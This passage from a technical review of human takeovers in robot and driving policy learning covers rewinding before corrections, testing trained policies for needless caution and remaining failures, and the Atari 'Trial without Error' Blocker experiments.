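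| Training data | Average success | Extra human control time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 30.9% | – |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Two rounds, operator chooses | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Two rounds, system chooses | 80.0% | 123 s |

Automatic switching gave better results than manual switching with about a third less human control. But the two methods differ in when corrections start as well as when they end, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from ending sooner. Shorter corrections can't explain the gain on one task, packing a towel in a box, where automatic switching used more human time than manual switching (112 seconds against 83) and still succeeded more often (84% against 60%).

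Returning control too soon also causes problems. In a test where the researchers moved a box just before the robot grasped its lid, the full system returned control correctly after every recovery. A version that checked only the camera images, not the policy's planned movements, returned control correctly after 56% of the recoveries that followed a correct takeover.

A stricter way to avoid unnecessary data is to end the whole episode when the correction ends. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this because, after the supervisor has acted, the later parts of the task begin in states that the policy might not reach by itself. In a simulated assembly task, policies improved faster when episodes ended after the correction than when the policy continued the task.

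### Going back before correcting

Another option for a late takeover is to move the robot back to an earlier state before the supervisor corrects it. *Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) stores the robot's last three seconds of movement. When the operator presses a button, the robot retraces its movements, and the operator then demonstrates the task from there. The policy copies the demonstration but not the backward movement.

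At the van, rewinding three seconds, or 30 steps, from step 48 would put the car at step 18, just before the error begins, so the supervisor could demonstrate the correct steering at step 20. Rewinding would be possible in a simulator but not on a road. For a slow drift with a delay of 120 steps, the same rewind would still start the correction 90 steps after the error began.

Wang and colleagues compared rewinding with direct takeover on a sandwich-making task. The scores give the share of steps completed after training:

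| Policy's success before training | Direct takeover | Rewind, then correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.91 |

They suggest that a weak policy makes so many mistakes that it first needs to learn how to recover, while a stronger policy gains more from examples of the step done correctly the first time. This result comes from one task, but it suggests that corrections after a late takeover can be valuable early in training even though they omit the original mistake.

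In RaC, the supervisor guides the robot back by hand to a state that is familiar from earlier demonstrations, then completes the current part of the task. The policy copies both parts, so it learns to retreat and try again. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the attempts are independent, three attempts give a 94% chance of success. With five hours of data, RaC's policy hung up a shirt in 78.3% of trials, while an earlier system, on a different robot, needed about 89 hours to reach 75%. RaC also learned more than a version of HG-DAgger from the same amount of data. But its policy may keep making the first mistake because it has learned to recover from it, and in simulation its successful runs took longer than those of any other method. Retreating also isn't always possible, for example when a car is already leaving the road.

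### Choosing how far to go back

A fixed rewind has the same weakness as a fixed blame window, because the right length varies. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) lets the system choose how far to rewind. The system continuously scores how much the attempt so far differs from the closest demonstration. When the score signals a failure, the robot returns to the latest step at which the score was no more than 20% of its current value. If the current score is 0.50, the robot goes back to the last step with a score of 0.10 or less.

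After ARMADA rewinds the arm, people put the objects back where they were, because reversing the arm's motion doesn't pick up a fallen mug. Over three rounds on four tasks, the success rate rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points, more than four times the gain with Sirius. The comparison involved differences besides the rewind, but removing the rewind from ARMADA also noticeably reduced the improvement.

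A simulator can restore the objects along with the robot. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, 2026), an AI model inspects recordings of failed attempts and chooses a state from which to correct. It usually chooses the earliest state where the evidence supports a useful correction, which may differ from the state where trouble first appears. A separate AI agent, not a person, then demonstrates the correction.

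Zhang also uses the policy to decide when the correction should stop. The policy tries to continue from the point where the agent finished. If it fails, the simulator returns to that point and the agent demonstrates more. This directly tests whether the correction has gone far enough, whereas AutoIntervene relies on similarity to past successes. A policy trained with these corrections succeeded in 88 of 100 test scenes, while one given the same amount of extra training on the original data succeeded in 78. In an earlier experiment with a different policy, the figures were 112 and 102 out of 130. Either difference could be due to chance.

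*FailPoint-X* also restores exact simulator states, but people make the corrections. The policy first runs with nobody supervising it, and the benchmark keeps only the attempts that failed, leaving out near misses. This avoids the needless takeovers found in ordinary logs, because nobody takes over an attempt that would have succeeded.

### What a successful rewind leaves unknown

Rewinding gives the supervisor a chance to demonstrate the missing skill, but it doesn't identify the mistake. The robot may succeed after a rewind only because it had another try. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a robot retreated when a detector predicted failure, then tried again with the same policy. Failure rates fell by 19–48% on a set of long simulated tasks, without any correction or retraining. Retrying may have helped because the arm returned to a slightly different position, the scene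 had changed, or the policy chose different actions by chance. The experiments didn't separate these explanations.

It would help to compare the correction with a plain retry from the same state, similar to the placebo in *ReplayRCA*. If the policy passes the van half the time when it restarts from step 18 without a correction, one success after a correction there is weak evidence about the original fault.

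It is also hard to tell whether the robot has gone back far enough. *RESCUE* (2026) restored saved states from 66 failed attempts by a robot policy and let the same policy continue. In 52 of them, no saved state gave the policy at least an even chance of success. In the other 14, the last state that did came a median of 7 steps after the first grasp attempt. In those of the 14 where the robot dropped the object, that state came a median of 34 steps before the drop. Returning to just before the drop would therefore often be too late for this policy. Other kinds of help, such as a scripted recovery, made more states recoverable, so the last useful moment to step in depends on who or what takes over.

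Locating the point of no return takes more than one rewind. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) estimates it by restoring many states from each failure and running the policy four times from each state. The estimated point is the earliest tested state from which all four runs fail, provided that all four also fail from every later tested state. Four runs are few, because a policy with a 30% chance of success from a given state would fail all four about 24% of the time. The estimate applies only to the policy tested, and a skilled supervisor might still succeed from a later state.

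Even a correction that starts in the right place may not fix the fault. After ARMADA's training, the policy still failed in some cases because it misjudged how a mug was turned or how deeply the gripper held it. Yu and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations of correct behaviour cannot fully solve such errors, because the policy must perceive the difference before it can choose the right action.

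## Testing the trained policy for needless avoidance and remaining failures

A policy trained on takeovers may avoid harmless situations, or it may still make the mistake that the supervisor stepped in to stop. Either failure can occur in a policy that needs few takeovers, so testers have to observe what the policy does without a supervisor.

### Why a low takeover rate proves little

Suppose two policies each draw 2 takeovers in 100 supervised runs, and researchers then run each of them 100 times with nobody supervising. The numbers are invented:

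| Policy | Takeovers in 100 supervised runs | Completed alone | Failed alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Careless | 2 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

The cautious policy stops before anything that looks like trouble, and a supervisor has little reason to take over from a stationary car. The careless policy was heading for about ten failures in the supervised runs too, but its supervisor caught only two in time, so a count of takeovers leaves out the other eight. The careless policy would look better than the cautious one if only completions were counted, and worse if only failures were.

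In an experiment by Pronovost and colleagues, a simulated lander learned to stay away from the ground. They tested each policy with the simulated supervisor to count takeovers, and again without it to measure success. RIFT's policies also avoided takeovers, but they still landed.

### A test in four parts

To separate the two problems, researchers can:

1. Run the policy without a supervisor, using a simulator if failure is dangerous, and sort the runs into completed, failed and neither.
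2. Time the runs, and compare the policy with a slowed-down copy of the one it replaced.
3. Run matched pairs of situations that share the same precursor, which is harmful in one and harmless in the other.
4. Run the policy with its supervisor as well, and compare the takeovers with the failures from part 1.

A policy with no failures in 100 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, which is another reason to use a simulator.

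The choice of test scenes also matters. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes a simulated driving test that researchers reconstructed from real takeover logs they had kept out of training. This is a good way to look for remaining failures, but somebody took over in every scene, so the test could miss a policy that has become overly cautious on ordinary roads. The researchers also had 154 stretches of expert driving without takeovers, which they used to test the component that scores planned paths. Running the finished policy in scenes like these would help to show needless avoidance. The takeovers can't serve as the correct answers because they only show where an operator stepped in, as Sa and colleagues acknowledge about their own detector.

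### Runs that neither finish nor fail

Unfinished runs are easy to overlook because many studies report only successes or only crashes. Zhu and colleagues report both for their roundabout and intersection tasks, and the remainder is the share of runs in which the car neither arrived nor ended its run early:

| Task | Method | Completed | Ended early | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Copying corrections | 61% | 36% | 3% |
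| | EIL | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| | LfDI | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Intersection | Copying corrections | 52% | 45% | 3% |
| | EIL | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| | LfDI | 51% | 40% | 9% |

EIL at the roundabout and LfDI at the intersection had fewer runs end early than copying corrections did, but they didn't complete more runs. Both methods teach the policy to avoid states marked as bad, which copying doesn't do, so some of the cars that neither ended early nor finished may have been waiting needlessly. Others may have been right to wait, because crashed cars sometimes blocked the intersection. The differences are about as large as the variation between results, so they only hint at needless waiting.

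### Separating good reactions from slow driving

Slower driving prevents some collisions by itself, so a policy can look safer without having learned to recognise danger. *OnCue* (2026), a study of road users who emerge from behind obstructions, checks for this. It compares a driving policy trained on generated dangerous scenes with one trained only on ordinary logs. It then slows the ordinary policy by shrinking its movement at every step until both policies cover the same distance when no hazard is present.

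Slowing down the old policy achieved 57% of the new policy's reduction in collisions. The slowed policy's collision rate was still 23.5 percentage points higher than the new policy's, and it rarely responded safely to the hazard. The new policy had therefore learned something beyond caution, though comparing only the old and new policies' collision rates would have overstated how much. Neither policy learned from takeovers, but the same check would work for one that did. If a car brakes near every parked van after training, testing a slowed copy of its old policy would show how much of the improvement came from braking.

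LfDI's slightly lower highway speed needs this check before anyone can call it needless caution, and so does a smaller slowdown in the sandwich experiment by Sa and colleagues. The median time per sandwich was 81 seconds for the policy trained with their detector and 75 seconds for the policy trained without it. The policy trained with the detector missed or damaged an ingredient at 2 of 120 steps, compared with 7 for the other policy.

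### Matched pairs at the parked van

For the van, one useful pair starts the car beside the same van at the same speed. In one version it is already drifting, as at step 30 of the first episode, and in the other it is on the correct path. The results have four combinations:

| | On course: passes normally | On course: stops or swings wide |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting: stays on the road | Both correct | Needless avoidance |
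| Drifting: leaves the road | Failure remains | Both problems |

A policy that stops at every van would pass the version of the test with the drift and fail only the version without it. A third version, with the drift but no van, would show whether the policy has learned to correct a drift only near vans. The car should also drive up to the van by itself from step 15, because a policy trained on late corrections may recover well from a drift but still start drifting on its own.

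*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) used pairs like these to test a driving policy that had not been trained on takeovers. In 38 simulated scenes, another car either drove on or stopped. The policy never hit the car when it drove on, but did in 42% of the scenes when it stopped. The researchers then set aside 14 scenes that didn't require braking, mostly because the policy's usual path already cleared the stopped car. In the remaining 24, the policy slowed by about 2 metres per second and still hit the car 13 times. A test that only checked for a reaction would have passed this policy. Each pair therefore needs a harmful version in which the old behaviour leads to failure, and the test needs to measure whether the reaction was sufficient.

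### Strict and lenient supervisors

Spencer and colleagues examined how a supervisor's strictness affects learning in their driving simulator. They tried five cost thresholds for a takeover, from −1 for the strictest simulated supervisor to 1 for the most lenient. After 200 steps, they measured how much worse the policy's actions were than the supervisor's on a fixed set of states.

The strict and lenient supervisors both slowed learning. The strict supervisor drove so much that the policy made few mistakes and encountered little variety, so each improvement required more supervision. If the supervisor always drove, EIL would become behavioural cloning. The lenient supervisor hardly ever took over, so the policy received few corrections and few signs that anything was wrong. The measure averages error over actions, so it doesn't show whether the poorer policies were overly cautious or dangerous.

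Too much help early in training can also slow learning. In *Mulligan* (2026), a robot learned a task by reinforcement learning. After 300,000 steps, it succeeded 90% of the time when trained without an operator, 78% when an operator made bursts of takeovers during the first 130,000 steps, and 94% when the operator joined at step 150,000. Each figure comes from a single training session, and a gripper fault affected part of the session with early help. The comparison also tests when in training the operator helps, not how early the operator acts within a run.

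Strictness is how small an error the supervisor will tolerate, while earliness is when the takeover comes relative to the error. Errors often grow, so a strict supervisor tends to object sooner. But a strict supervisor who looks away may take over from the drifting car only at step 48. A lenient supervisor who watches closely may take over at the same step, because the car has only just come too close to the edge. The strict supervisor would have objected as soon as the drift was visible, so the labels should reach far back, whereas by the lenient supervisor's standards only the last few steps were bad. A lenient supervisor who tolerates drifting but fears a crash with the van may also take over at step 15, before any error.

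The simulated supervisor in the EIL experiment reacted without delay and always looked the same distance ahead, scoring each action over its 15-step planned path. Only its strictness varied, so the comparison can't show what happens when two supervisors with the same standards act at different times.

### Blocking catastrophes in video games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train policies on three Atari games without a single catastrophe, which they defined separately for each game. A person saw each action the policy proposed and could replace it before it took effect. The policy also received a penalty for each blocked action. After 4.5 hours, a neural network called the *Blocker*, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over supervision for another 12 to 24 hours.

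The researchers chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the person could wait until one was imminent:

| Game | Catastrophe | Action the person blocked | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | A downward move near the zone | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own barriers | The shot itself | None |
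| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | A move about to cost a life | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision |

They contrast these with losing a point in Pong, where the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier, so blocking the last move would be too late.

*Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides by Evans, one of the researchers, reports that in Pong the person's blocking kept the paddle at least 20 units from the zone. The Blocker needed to stop downward moves just above that distance, but stopping them much beyond 23 units would restrict the policy needlessly. In this analysis, it blocked some safe moves, and the policy's final score was slightly lower than that of a policy that was penalised but never blocked. The unblocked policy caused hundreds of catastrophes while learning. Below 20 units, the Blocker also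 stopped most upward moves, which would have taken the paddle away from the zone. It had no examples from there, because the person had always acted before the paddle got that close.

Some of this caution was deliberate. Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker's threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe in their data, accepting false alarms, and planned to raise it if the policy couldn't learn the game. In their published results, the policies under the Blocker scored better overall than those that only received penalties.

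Space Invaders produced a clearer case of needless avoidance. After being blocked from shooting the left-hand barrier, the policy stayed to the left of it, where it had not been penalised, and for many games never went under the other two. The blocks had come at the right moment, so early timing didn't cause the avoidance. The avoidance also kept the person from collecting examples at the other barriers, which would have taken an estimated 70 hours. The researchers solved this by starting some games in the centre or on the right.

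In Road Runner, the first version of the Blocker seemed to work for 16 million frames, so a shorter test would have missed its failure. The policy then learned to move to the top right corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it, which earned points by repeating part of the level. The Blocker had probably not learned to recognise that position, and the death rate rose almost to the level without supervision. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of 20,000 frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

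The policy could also remain unsafe behind a perfect Blocker. In Pong, it still attempted a catastrophic move about once every 80 games, because continued training made it forget the penalties. The attempts stopped when the researchers ended training and had the policy always choose its most probable action. A test without supervision should therefore use the exact version that will be deployed. The researchers also tested the Blocker on a policy trained to seek out the forbidden zone, and the Blocker still prevented every catastrophe.

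### Later evidence on early and late takeovers

Evans suggested that people could create a large safety margin by blocking actions well before they become dangerous. This would leave room for human error and might make the rule easier to learn. However, in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), which used an automatic safety controller instead of a person, a larger margin led to earlier interventions and more conservative behaviour, while a smaller one led to more safety violations. When the controller took over abruptly and its goal conflicted with the task, frequent interventions also made the value estimates unstable, and learning stalled while the interventions continued.

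Pronovost and colleagues provide the cleanest test of late takeovers, because they kept the supervisor's standard fixed and delayed only its response. The supervisor stopped the simulated lander a set number of steps after an unacceptable action, or at the end of the run if that came first. They then measured successful landings without the supervisor:

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
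| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's results at moderate delays are too uncertain to rank, with margins of 20 points or more, but its performance clearly collapses at 32 steps. RIFT did well because it stayed close to a starting policy that already contained useful information about landing. It made no meaningful improvement on a starting policy that was trained only to avoid takeovers and landed nearly half the time. The success rates in the table don't show whether RLIF's unsuccessful landers crashed or stayed in the air.

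In another test, the supervisor missed some bad steps at random. If a bad stretch continues, a missed step only delays the takeover. With a 90% chance of missing each step, the takeover comes nine steps late on average. At that rate, RIFT still landed 99% of the time, and RLIF 45%. False alarms harmed RIFT more than missed steps did, because each one ended the run and prevented RIFT from learning from what would have followed. When 99% of otherwise successful landings would have triggered a false alarm, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%.

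Needless takeovers can also change how a policy behaves without making it fail. In another experiment, the supervisor stopped the lander at descent speeds that an expert would normally use. RIFT's policies still landed, but they approached more slowly than the expert or the starting policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. Timing the runs would reveal the slower approach, which wouldn't show up in a success rate.

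How the system records a takeover can produce similar avoidance. When Pronovost and colleagues treated each takeover as the true end of the task, the policy learned to avoid takeovers and stopped succeeding. The takeovers carried no penalty, but ending the run early cut off all later reward. The team prevented this by adding the estimated value of the next state, so the target for a step with a takeover is −1 + γV(s′).

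Failures also remained in the walking-figure experiment by Zhu and colleagues. With the same number of expert actions, policies that copied highly delayed corrections ended their runs early about three times as often as policies that copied prompt ones (6.69 against 2.14 on the study's measure). However, the researchers created the delay by making the simulated supervisor more tolerant, so the result does not separate the effect of late corrections from the effect of a more lenient supervisor.

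### From symptom to remedy

The same symptom can have several causes. To check a suspected labelling mistake, researchers can change only the labels, retrain with the same data and settings, and repeat the test. If the symptom remains, the cause may be something else, such as limits on what the policy can perceive.

| Symptom without a supervisor | Likely labelling mistake | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
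| Stops or swings wide at a harmless precursor | The blame window covered correct steps before anticipatory takeovers | Leave those steps unlabelled, simulate what would have followed, and add safe runs past the same precursor |
| Rarely fails, but is slow or leaves runs unfinished | Takeovers carry a penalty and finishing carries no reward | Reward completion, or keep the policy close to one that already does the task |
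| Recovers from an error but keeps making it | The data contain only late corrections, or the window missed the error onset | Rewind before correcting, or have supervisors grade their delay and compare whole segments |
| Corrects sudden errors but not slow drifts | The window was too short for mild errors, and earlier faulty steps counted as good | Leave a gap before the window, or allow for a longer delay after mild errors |
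| Fails in ways that rarely led to a takeover | Failures that nobody prevented went unpunished, as under RLIF | Record failures separately and add unsupervised runs |
| Avoids a whole area after a few takeovers there | The data contain no acceptable steps from that area | Start some runs inside the area |
| Starts failing in a new way late in training | Some labels are wrong, or the new states have none | Check the labels by hand and resume human supervision when new states appear |
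| Avoids takeovers even when they carry no penalty | The system recorded each takeover as the end of the task | Include the value of the next state in the target |
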